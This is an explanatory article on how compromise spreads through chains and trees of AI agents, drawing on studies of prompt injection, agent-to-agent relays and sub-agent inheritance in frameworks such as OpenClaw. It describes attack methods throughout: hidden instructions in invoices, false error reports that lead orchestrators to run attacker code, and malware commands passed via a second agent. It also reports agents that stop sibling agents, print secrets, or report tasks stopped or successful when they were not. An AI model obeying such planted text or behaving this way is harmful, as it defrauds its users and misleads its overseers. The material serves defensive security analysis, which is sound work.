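# How a compromise can spread through chains of AI agents, and why security alerts may miss it

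## What is a delegation chain, and when is an agent compromised?

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Companies use agents to write code, sort email, search documents and enter data into business systems. Many agents can now hand part of a task to another agent, or create a new one while they run. A delegation chain is the sequence from a user, through one or more agents, to the agent that finally acts.

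Chains matter for security because their agents often have different access. An attacker who controls an agent near the start may be able to use every agent after it, including some with access that the first one lacks. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on agents with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies also warn that an agent with too many permissions can amplify a single compromise.

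### How an agent works

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes an agent as a cycle of perception, reasoning and action. The software around the model, called the framework, combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, saved notes and the results of earlier steps into one text. The model reads that text and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A tool can be a command line, a code interpreter, a web service or a connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call external tools and data sources.

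An agent's memory is whatever it keeps for later steps. Cai and colleagues divide it into the context window (the text of the active conversation), external databases that the agent searches, and files that persist between sessions. A bad instruction in the context window disappears when the conversation ends, but if the agent has copied it into a file, it can reappear in later sessions.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

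An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or directs to do part of a task. Spawning is when a running agent creates a sub-agent. In its summary of the joint guidance, the law firm Reed Smith notes that each agent in such a system has its own model, inputs, tools, permissions and memory.

An orchestrator spawns another agent through an ordinary tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool is called "Agent", and the parent calls it with a text description of the job. Anything that can influence the model's choice of tools can therefore also influence which agents are created and what instructions they get. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these products, observed in March that coding agents now widely support spawning.

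Products differ in who decides to create sub-agents and whether those sub-agents can create more. Anthropic lets the model decide when to create sub-agents and how many. Those sub-agents can create others, so one prompt can produce a tree of agents, although developers can cap the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once and the money spent. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex creates sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, and those sub-agents cannot create more, according to its documentation, *Subagents*. The open-source agent OpenClaw also stops at one level unless someone changes a setting, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*. Agents from different products or companies can also work together through A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks.

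Sub-agents also differ in how long they last. A task-oriented agent, as Cai and colleagues call it, starts from predefined instructions, does one piece of work, returns its output and keeps nothing. A session-based agent continues a conversation over many turns, accumulates history, and may create short-lived agents. OpenClaw offers both, as a one-shot "run" and a persistent "session". Under OpenClaw's newer guidance, persistent sessions are only for cases where the user asks for one or needs to come back and steer the work.

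A long-lived agent that picks up a bad instruction still has it hours later. A short-lived agent doesn't carry the instruction into its next task, but if the fault is in its predefined instructions, every new copy will have the same fault. The distinction between the two kinds is not strict, though. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code sub-agent that has finished its task can usually resume later with its full history, except for two built-in types used for exploring code and planning. A security team would therefore often be wrong to assume that a finished sub-agent is gone.

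### Hidden instructions and confused deputies

The agent loop puts everything into one text, so a supplier's email and the developer's instructions end up side by side. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply, even though the candidate never had access to the system.

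David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns colleagues against assuming that instructions planted in a language model's input can be stopped the way SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this attack because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and they can mark which is which. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training and careful labelling can make a model less likely to obey planted text, he writes, but there may never be a complete fix for current models.

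It also matters for Codex's rule about explicit requests. If the model itself judges what counts as a request from the user, the rule depends on the model telling user requests apart from other text, which prompt injection makes harder.

This problem is related to an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

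Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify which one it was relying on for a given file. Hardy wanted to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

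Like the compiler, an agent that reads email acts with its own permissions, and the text it acts on comes partly from its user and partly from strangers. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because text from both sources mixes inside the model. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For an orchestrator, those tools include other agents.

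### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose a company runs an agent, R, that reads the accounts department's mailbox and can create sub-agents. A clerk asks R to process the morning's invoices, and R creates three sub-agents: D reads the shared drive, W makes web requests, and P writes to the accounting system. R can't do any of these three things itself.

One of the invoice emails contains an instruction that the clerk can't see on the screen but R can read. The instruction is to send the company's supplier contracts to an outside address and change the bank account on record for one supplier. If R follows it, the attacker doesn't need to break into anything else. R asks D for the contracts, gives them to W with the address, and asks P to update the bank account. The chain from the clerk through R to P does the most direct financial damage.

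Some of these agents may not have seen the email. Under the default that Anthropic describes, a sub-agent starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent can pass it content only in the text of the assignment.

| Agent | What it can do | Does it see the email's text? | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Read the mailbox, create sub-agents | Yes, including the hidden part | The clerk's request and the email together |
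| D | Read the shared drive | Only if R quotes it | R's request for the contracts |
| W | Make web requests | Only if R quotes it | R's request to send files, and the files |
| P | Write to the accounting system | Only if R quotes it | R's request to change a bank account |

R might well quote it. P needs amounts and dates, and the simplest way for R to supply them is to paste in the invoice, in which case P reads the hidden instruction first-hand. A fork, a sub-agent that begins with a copy of the parent's whole conversation, would see the email too, and both Anthropic and OpenClaw offer forks. (Files, permissions and credentials can also pass to a sub-agent at its creation, with consequences of their own.)

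When R does not quote the email, the separation keeps the hidden text away from P but also removes any sign that something is wrong. P gets a plain request from its own orchestrator and can't compare it with the email or the clerk's original words. An agent is compromised if its actions serve instructions that its user or operator did not authorise, so P is compromised even though it has never read a malicious sentence and is doing what its developers built it to do.

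Text also travels back up the chain. W may fetch a web page containing planted instructions and repeat them in its report to R. Claude Code scans such reports for text that imitates its control markers or mentions permission settings, but Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious.

### Three ways to the same wrong payment

Suppose the clerk later finds that a supplier's bank account has changed. The hidden instruction is one possible explanation. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls that case "agent goal hijack" in its top ten risks for agents.

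Another possibility is that someone stole the access token that P uses and logged into the accounting system directly. In that case no agent made a decision, and P may not have been running. OWASP puts leaked credentials under identity and privilege abuse. The fix is to cancel the token. That would not help if R were hijacked, because R would keep directing P, and P would use the new token as it had used the old one.

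There may also have been no attacker. In that case, the clerk asked R to tidy up the supplier records, R passed the request on to P, and P merged two suppliers with similar names because its permissions allowed it to. A search for malicious content would find nothing. The problems to fix are the vague request and P's permission to edit bank details.

People often confuse these three conditions, and the standard categories separate them only partly. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes tool misuse as covering ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege as well as poisoned inputs, and identity and privilege abuse as including agents that unintentionally reuse or leak credentials they inherited. A count of incidents in those categories would not show how many involved an attacker. One condition can also cause or worsen another. A steered agent can leak a credential,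 and whoever takes control of R can use spare permissions that have caused no trouble for months. Only the steered agent, though, is compromised in the sense defined above.

Control might spread from R only to D, W and P, or it might also reach agents that they create, agents at other companies and R's own later sessions. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, locate the failure at the point where a system trusts one agent's message by default, as P trusts R's. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists the takeover of a whole network from one compromised sub-agent among three "production incidents". But the entry describes what such an agent can do and gives no victim or date, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a case.

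The compromise may go unnoticed. The company probably has an email gateway, which checks messages for malicious links, attachments and forged senders, but the invoice may contain none of these. It probably also has endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches processes, files and connections on a computer and raises alerts. Whether either product would react depends on how it produces alerts, and every agent in the example has used only tools it had permission to use. The clerk may not notice either. In a nested OpenClaw chain, for instance, each level receives results only from the agents directly below it, and the user gets the main agent's account of them. In this example, R would give the clerk that account.

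## How does a compromised agent turn the agents it talks to?

In the invoice example, agent P changes a supplier's bank account because R sends it a request to do so. A compromise spreads the same way in any chain. An agent reads planted text, which influences what its model writes next. The framework delivers that output to another agent as a task, a report or a note. The second agent's model reads it alongside its own instructions and either acts on it or writes something that passes the influence on.

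P receives the text as a task from its orchestrator rather than as a stranger's email, so the text's origin is lost. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that developers train models mainly to be helpful in conversation, which attackers can exploit.

If the first agent copies the planted words into its output, those words can turn every later agent that reads them. A plain request to change a bank account may get the account changed, but it gives P no reason to pass anything on.

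### Down, as a task

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) measured how much it matters whether planted text copies itself from agent to agent. They simulated an application whose agents worked in sequence. The first read emails, PDF files or web pages, and later ones, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari compared planted text that made each agent repeat it to the next with planted text that only made the first agent pass on a command.

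When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the version without copying often failed to get past the second agent. The copying version got further, although it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared the full history. A single agent that dropped the text broke the chain when histories were partial, whereas with a full history, later agents could still read the text in the earlier messages.

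Copying also made the attack less effective in some cases. To steal data, the attacker needed at least three agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write code that sent them out. With a full history and more than three agents, the version without copying did about 8% better on average. Lee and Tiwari think this is because copying gave each agent the extra job of reproducing the text.

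The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often garbled the planted text or did nothing useful with it. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the text, but when it complied, it copied the text accurately and carried out the task. Both models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. A line of agents is also harder to take over than the company in the invoice example, where R can reach P in one step without any copying.

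### Up, as a result

A report from a sub-agent can do as much damage as a task from an orchestrator, because the orchestrator decides what to do next partly from what its sub-agents report. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted text in files and web pages that looked like an error report. The agent that read the text reported the error to the orchestrator, which took it for a real problem and tried to solve it by telling a code-running agent to run the attacker's program.

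Each of these agents kept doing its job. The first reported what it had found, the orchestrator tried to finish the user's request, and the last ran the program that the orchestrator named. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

The researchers tested five orchestrators across three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Crew AI worked only with the OpenAI models. They varied the style of the false error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times.

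In the main test, which began with a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are approximate, because the plain means of the per-model figures run from just under 50% to 77%. Rates for individual combinations of model and orchestrator ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini with one of AutoGen's orchestrators. When a single page held both the false report and the program, AutoGen's rates fell to between 19% and 22%.

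A model's refusals may do little to protect the system around it. When a user directly asked GPT-4o systems to run this kind of malicious code, they refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But when the request came through a false report, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator.

Three older prompt injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time, and Triedman and colleagues conclude that their own attack is different from indirect prompt injection, a term they use for attacks on a single agent's reasoning. Their attack is still indirect prompt injection in the wider sense of planted instructions that an agent follows. The failure of three known templates doesn't show that these systems resist planted commands in general.

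### Across, to an agent with more access

A compromised agent may be able to benefit from another agent's permissions just by sending it messages, without having created or managed it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built a system with two agents. One answered users' questions from a collection of documents and had no command line. The other had a command line and carried out the first agent's requests. In one document, the researchers hid an instruction to run a command, which the first agent passed to the second. They counted an attempt as a success if malware ran and gave them control of the test machine.

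For comparison, they also sent the command directly to an agent with a command line and hid it in a document that such an agent retrieved. The results changed considerably between versions of the paper. The first two columns of figures give the share of models that the researchers classed as vulnerable. The last column gives the approximate share of all model-and-prompt combinations that worked, counted from the current version's detailed results.

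| How the command arrived | First version, 17 models | Current version, 18 models | Combinations that worked, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, in a user's request | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| In a retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| From another agent | 82.4% | 100% | 82% |

The 100% figure is therefore correct for the current version, but it means only that every model obeyed another agent at least once in up to 18 attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts on each model, up to three times each, and called the model vulnerable if any attempt worked. The first version describes only one malicious message, so the extra attempts probably explain part of the rise.

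Counted by combination, requests from another agent succeeded only about eight percentage points more often than direct ones. Most of the difference came from the models that were best at refusing. Llama 4 ran the malware for none of the six prompts when they came from a user or a document, but for most when they came through another agent. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from one prompt to four, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from six to five.

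Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply looser rules to other agents than to people. Their experiment can't fully establish that, because the direct prompts wrapped the command in urgent or manipulative language, while the second agent received only the command. Its developers had also instructed it to expect requests from other agents. It may have complied because the suspicious wording was gone or because of those instructions. Both conditions also hold in the invoice example, though, where P gets a clean request from the orchestrator it is supposed to serve.

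The researchers kept the standing instructions minimal to test how safe the models were without extra hardening. The newest models tested date from mid-2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the agents companies run today. Researchers could repeat such tests on newer models with *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems that includes impersonation and colluding agents.

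### Sideways, through shared memory

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Suppose R saves a note to a shared file saying that a supplier has changed banks. P may read the note a week later and treat it as fact, even if R has stopped running. Jing and colleagues warn that a compromise is much harder to undo once shared memory is involved.

Most of the evidence for this route is about planting false entries in memory. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that did this using only queries to the agent, with a 98.2% injection success rate. But a planted entry does nothing until an agent retrieves it and acts on it. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so it is hard to say how often the whole sequence would work.

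Two older simulations show how memory affects spread when each agent has its own memory. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs. All used LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both text and images. The researchers put one specially made image into one agent's memory. That agent showed it to the next, which stored it and showed it to others. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly every agent was giving harmful answers.

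Gu and colleagues also worked out when such a spread dies out. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the questions in a chat, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term is divided by two because only half the agents ask questions in each round. When carriers are rare, each one creates about β/2 new carriers per round and loses the image with probability γ. The image therefore spreads only if β is greater than 2γ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up carrying the image. If γ rises to 0.4, the image eventually disappears. Gu and colleagues had no practical defence that achieves this.

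Lee and Tiwari found a similar dependence on memory in simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. When the planted text also raised its own importance score, it reached all ten agents in the smallest town by about the fifth turn. When it did not, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

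Companies don't usually arrange their agents as random pairs in a town, so neither simulation predicts how fast a compromise would spread in an office. But the simulations suggest that the spread depends partly on how long agents keep a message and how they choose what to recall.

### What stops a relay

A malicious command passed between agents stops spreading if the next agent refuses it and nothing else completes the job. Lupinacci and colleagues saw models recognise the malicious command and refuse it, especially when it came from a document. But an orchestrator is built to try another way when one attempt fails. In one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but the file-reading agent wrote one with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it.

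Warnings can also get lost between agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and said so in code comments. But it still reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the program. A refusal would protect the system better if it ended the whole task, or at least reached the orchestrator in a form that software could act on.

Summaries can break a relay by accident. If R reports only that an invoice is for £4,000 and due on Friday, it doesn't pass on the hidden instruction. Lee and Tiwari recorded similar failures, in which an agent copied the planted text incompletely. But a summary can leave out the attacker's wording and still repeat the attacker's claim. For example, "The file can't be opened normally" is a fair summary of a false error report, and an orchestrator may act on it just as it would on the original.

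Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each agent's output so that the next agent could tell it apart from a user's request. The label alone did not prevent the spread, but they report that it worked well when combined with other defences. A label restores some of the information about where text came from that is lost when agents pass it on, but the next model still has to weigh that information correctly.

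With a narrower message format, the model no longer has to make that judgement. If P's software accepts only an invoice number, an amount and a date, R has no way to ask for a new bank account. A message in this format can contain a false amount, so a fraudulent invoice could still get through.

Lupinacci and colleagues' tests with restricted tools support this idea, but the protection depends on how well the tool checks what it receives. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for checking whether a computer answers on a network. When the malicious command came through another agent, all three models passed only the computer's address to the tool, and the attack failed. When it came directly or in a document, they passed the malicious part as well, and the tool ran it. With a file-search tool that could also run other programs, the attack worked even through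 another agent.

### Four handovers in a row

If handovers succeed or fail independently, an attack is less likely to get through a long chain than a short one, because each handover is another chance for it to fail. For example, if each handover succeeds with probability 0.8, four in a row succeed with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, so this calculation is not a reliable estimate of how much safer a long chain is.

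Agents in the same system often run on the same model, so text that works on one will probably work on the next. Gu and colleagues' single image could spread so far partly because every agent shared a model. Suppose half of all planted texts have a 0.95 chance of succeeding at each handover and the other half have a 0.65 chance. The average is 0.8, but the chance of four successes in a row is about 0.50, compared with 0.41 if every text had a 0.8 chance at each handover. If 80% of texts worked on every agent and the rest worked on none, the chance would be 0.8.

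Retries also raise the figure. If an orchestrator retries each failed handover once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each handover succeeds with probability 0.96, and all four succeed with probability about 0.85. A shared history can have a similar effect, because the text can reach later agents even if one in the middle ignores it.

Other conditions lower the probability, so 0.41 is neither a maximum nor a minimum. Each rewrite may damage the planted text, and agents with different models, roles or message formats may fail in different ways. The probability can also change along the chain as the text takes on a new form. For example, Llama 4 rejected every malicious prompt from users and documents but ran most of those that came through another agent.

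An attacker also doesn't always need four handovers. R can reach P in one, with a 0.8 probability of success in this illustration. If R instead tries three agents, any of which would serve the attacker's purpose, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.2³, or about 0.99, again assuming independence.

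## What does a new sub-agent inherit from a compromised parent?

A compromised agent can compromise another by message only if its model writes text that works on the recipient. A compromise can also spread when an agent creates a sub-agent, because the framework can copy the parent's conversation, instruction files, tools and credentials into the child. Any planted text in the copied material reaches the child word for word, even if the parent's model would have garbled it in a message.

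Cai and colleagues studied this copying by assuming an attacker already controls one agent and examining what its sub-agents inherit. They defined rules that a safe framework should follow, then tested OpenClaw against them.

### Three rules for a tree of agents

In this model, agents form a tree with the main agent at the root, and every other agent has one parent. Each agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, and each role has its own set of tools and services. A new child inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.

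Let b be a child of a, and let m(a) and m(b) be the memories they can use. The rules are:

- Memory isolation: m(b) ⊆ m(a) if b should inherit everything, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) if it should inherit only the selected part σ(a, b), and m(b) = ∅ if it should inherit nothing.
- Resource access: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is b's role and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services for that role.
- Termination: an agent can stop another only if it has the power to stop agents and is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.

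The memory rule limits how much a child receives, but it doesn't require the content to be safe. If child b is supposed to inherit all of parent a's memory and a has read a malicious email, b can receive the email without breaking the rule. A partial copy can include the email too.

Cai and colleagues found four weaknesses. Sub-agents can receive too much memory, have tools their roles don't need, keep bad text after the parent no longer has it, and stop their siblings.

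### The parent's memory

For the memory test, the researchers ran OpenClaw in an isolated container and talked to its agents through a Discord server. They kept most default settings but turned on command-line access. They told the main agent to read a shared file and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell history jokes. After changing the file, they sent the sub-agent the keyword, and it reported the new contents.

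The sub-agent must have read the file itself, because the copied conversation could only have contained the old contents. So it had received the main agent's rule and followed it, even though the rule had nothing to do with its job. But the rule was harmless and the researchers had given it openly, so the model had little reason to refuse. We can't infer from this result how often a sub-agent would obey a malicious instruction that the main agent had picked up from a document.

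Cai and colleagues say that OpenClaw's sub-agents receive the parent's complete chat history in practice. By May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described sub-agents as starting with an empty conversation unless the caller asks for a copy of the parent's. Sub-agents attached to a chat thread are an exception and start with a copy by default. Discord was the only chat service that supported these threads, so the experiment may have used this exception. The default may also have changed, because the documentation is newer than the version the researchers tested.

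In OpenClaw, a child that starts with an empty conversation still receives five files from the agent's workspace, including the agent's standing instructions and notes about the user. It doesn't receive the file meant for long-term memory. If a compromised parent could write the attacker's instruction into one of the five files, the child would read it.

### The parent's tools and credentials

An inherited instruction does more damage if the sub-agent has powerful tools. By default, OpenClaw sub-agents get every tool except those for managing sessions and the system. A sub-agent that tells jokes could therefore run commands, access files and browse the web.

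To show the consequences, Cai and colleagues told a sub-agent to run a disguised program and to make it start whenever the user logged in. The sub-agent did both, and OpenClaw neither blocked it nor asked for confirmation. The researchers had turned on the command line themselves, and they gave these orders directly to the sub-agent, so the test did not involve an inherited instruction. The test still shows that OpenClaw did not limit the sub-agent to the tools its job required.

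An administrator can shorten the list of tools, but separating credentials is harder. OpenClaw lets a sub-agent use the main agent's credentials for any service where it has none of its own, and according to the documentation, full separation "is not supported yet". In the invoice example, D could still use R's login for the mailbox even if D were given a login only for the shared drive.

Like OpenClaw, other agent systems let sub-agents keep their parents' permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sub-agents in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could write files outside their assigned folder, with each tool in three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could do so exactly when its parent could.

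This result bears on attenuation, the rule that each step of a delegation chain passes on no more authority than it holds, and preferably less. The sub-agents in these tests had the same authority as their parents, which is within the rule's limit but isn't the preferred reduction. The test covered only one kind of permission, and five runs for each combination of product and mode are too few to rule out rare exceptions.

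A child may also be able to get credentials that nobody gave it. In all three products, Li and colleagues found that a process could read secrets, such as access keys, from another process run by the same user. When they asked an agent to read such a secret, it printed the secret in five of five runs on Codex and four of five on Claude Code. On Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time. The researchers used the same model throughout and attribute the masking to the model's behaviour, not to a limit in the software around it.

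### Power over siblings

In another test, Cai and colleagues had the main agent create two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and one to update it every ten seconds. The researchers then told the first sub-agent to stop the second, and it did. Neither was the other's parent, so this broke the termination rule. An attacker could use the same ability to stop a sub-agent that checks the others' work.

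The researchers attribute the stop to the agent's reasoning, not to a separate tool call. But some software has to carry out a model's decision to stop another agent, and the researchers don't identify which. This makes it hard to tell which fault OpenClaw would need to fix.

The version number adds to the uncertainty. According to *OpenClaw* (2026), a GitHub security advisory from March, low-level sub-agents could stop or redirect their siblings until version 2026.3.11. Cai and colleagues tested "Version 3.13". If that means 2026.3.13, OpenClaw had already fixed this flaw, and their sub-agent must have used another route, possibly the command line that the researchers had turned on.

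Redirecting a sibling can be worse than stopping it. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 because a sub-agent in a sandbox (a restricted environment) could make a sibling use its wider permissions on the sub-agent's behalf. This is another case of a confused deputy, and it gives the sandboxed sub-agent more authority than its parent chose to give it.

Later advisories show that such limits can fail. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35662* (2026) records that some low-level sub-agents could still send messages to sessions outside their permitted scope. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* (2026) reports that a restricted sub-agent could create a session through ACP, which OpenClaw uses to run outside agents such as Claude Code, and that the new session did not inherit the limits on tree depth or number of children. VulnCheck rates this second flaw as low in severity, but a company that relied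 on the depth limit would have had less protection than it had configured.

### Other models and frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenClaw with models from five more vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The main behaviours appeared with all five. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses come from the framework and that changing the model "provides no meaningful security improvement".

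This is a good argument about copying, since the framework copies the same conversation whichever model it runs. It is weaker on whether the sub-agent then obeys the copied text, because models may differ in how often they do. Cai and colleagues give no success rates or numbers of attempts for any model, so a model that obeyed one time in ten could count the same as one that always obeyed.

The researchers also compared OpenClaw's design with those of Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source frameworks. Both create only task-oriented sub-agents, which don't receive the parent's full conversation, so planted text reaches them only if the parent includes it in the assignment. Neither framework has the long-lived sub-agents that the researchers used to stop a sibling agent.

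Some of the weaknesses remain. Neither framework checks each tool call against the child's role, and neither tells a running child that its parent has been corrected. Hermes asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands, but this only helps if the user recognises the danger. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so a new feature could introduce the same weaknesses.

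### Does one injection reach every descendant?

Cai and colleagues say that under unrestricted memory inheritance, one injection spreads to every descendant. Their proof assumes that the main agent's memory contains planted text and that each new sub-agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory. Every child then has the text, as does every grandchild, and so on down the tree. They accept that this is a worst case, because a sub-agent with a narrow assignment may never receive the text.

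A child that already existed when its parent read the malicious email can't have inherited the email, although the parent could still send it in a message. By default, OpenClaw limits the tree to one level by withholding the spawning tool from sub-agents, so "every descendant" means the main agent's direct children, with at most five active at once. An administrator can raise the depth limit to five levels.

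*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agent programs, mostly for coding, and found that one of them, Aider, creates no sub-agents.

Even if the planted text reaches every descendant, some may ignore it. Suppose the main agent is compromised and the tree grows for three generations, with three children for each agent. If every child obeys the text, all 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 descendants are compromised.

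Suppose that each child of a compromised parent obeys the text with probability 0.3, and passes it on only if it obeys. If each compromised agent has three children, an average of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of them are compromised. The first generation therefore has 0.9 compromised agents on average, the second has 0.81 and the third has 0.729, for a total of about 2.4 compromised sub-agents over three generations. In about a third of cases (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), none of the main agent's three children obeys, and the compromise does not spread beyond the main agent.

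More generally, let n be the number of children per agent and q the probability that a child of a compromised parent obeys. Generation g has (nq)ᵍ compromised agents on average. The numbers grow from one generation to the next if

nq > 1, or equivalently q > 1/n.

With three children per agent, the threshold is one in three, so q = 0.3 is just below it. If q rises to 0.4, the average total over three generations rises from 2.4 to 4.4. With five children per agent, the threshold falls to 0.2, so an agent that creates more children needs a more resistant model to keep the same compromise from growing.

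Below the threshold, the average total approaches nq/(1 − nq) as the tree gets deeper. For three children and q = 0.3, that limit is 9. Above the threshold, the average grows without limit, but a particular compromise may still die out early. With three children and q = 0.4, about 56% of compromises die out, even in an endless tree.

Under full copying, the framework copies the text to a child's own children even if that child ignores it, so all 39 descendants have the text. If each obeys with probability 0.3, an average of 11.7 are compromised, almost five times as many as when only obedient agents pass the text on.

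The figure of 2.4 also assumes that agents respond independently, which is as doubtful here as in a chain of handovers. If 30% of planted texts worked on every agent and the rest on none, the average would be 11.7 even without full copying. These numbers are not forecasts, because Cai and colleagues did not measure how likely agents are to obey planted text.

### Cleaning the parent too late

Suppose someone removes the planted text from the main agent after two generations exist. The main agent's future children will be clean, but its existing descendants keep their copies, and the nine agents in the second generation can still create the third.

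| Assumption | Compromised agents left after the root is clean | Added by the third generation |
|---|---|---|
| Every child obeys | 12 | 27 |
| Each obeys with probability 0.3, and only obedient agents pass the text on | 1.7 on average | 0.7 on average |
| Each obeys with probability 0.3, and the framework copies the text to every child | 3.6 on average | 8.1 on average |

In the first and last cases, all 12 existing descendants still carry the text, and the next generation brings the total to 39. Cleaning the root at this point does not affect any of them. OpenClaw's default depth limit would prevent a second generation, but any children already running could still hold the text.

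Cai and colleagues' argument for this weakness is sound for any child that starts with a private copy and receives no later updates. For the same reason, the child can also miss a useful correction. If the clerk tells R to stop paying a supplier, a sub-agent that R created a minute earlier may still make the payment.

Their demonstration shows a real but slightly different fault, which arises when two agents use one file at the same time. The main agent checked a shared file marked "safe" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a sub-agent changed the marking to "compromised". The main agent's record still listed the file as safe because nothing had notified the main agent of the change. The researchers did not test whether a child continues an attack after its compromised parent has been cleaned.

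Li and colleagues' tests show that removing text from even one agent can be difficult. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, deleting a memory file didn't remove its text from the transcript, the saved record of the session. All three products load the transcript when a user resumes the session, so a security team could delete a memory file containing a malicious instruction and later reload that instruction by resuming the session.

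Stopping an agent's work can also fail. In all five tests, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex stopped its task, while Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. These tests involved background processes, not compromised sub-agents, but a team cleaning up after an attack might rely on the same controls.

OpenClaw's stop command stops an agent and its descendants, according to its documentation. This is a better first step than editing the main agent's memory, because it prevents existing children from creating more. Restarting the OpenClaw server is less reliable, because OpenClaw can resume interrupted sub-agents, which have no time limit by default. After stopping all the agents, the team would still need to clean the shared files and transcripts before resuming any session.

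### Fixes that nobody has tested

Cai and colleagues propose three fixes and explain how each would have changed the outcome of their demonstrations, but they did not build the fixes and rerun the attacks.

The first fix is a capability registry. When a parent creates a child, the registry records which tools the child's role requires and which other agents the child may stop. These entries can't change later, and the parent can't grant anything it lacks. The framework checks every action against the registry. In the demonstrations, this check would have blocked the sub-agent's request to run the disguised program, because telling jokes or fetching a price doesn't require a command line.

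The registry would not prevent the fraud in the invoice example. P's role allows it to write to the accounting system, so a request to change a bank account could pass the check. The registry also has to control every way of performing an action. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, but the agent wrote the file through the command line in all five runs. An agent whose role includes an unrestricted command line may have access to much more than the registry lists.

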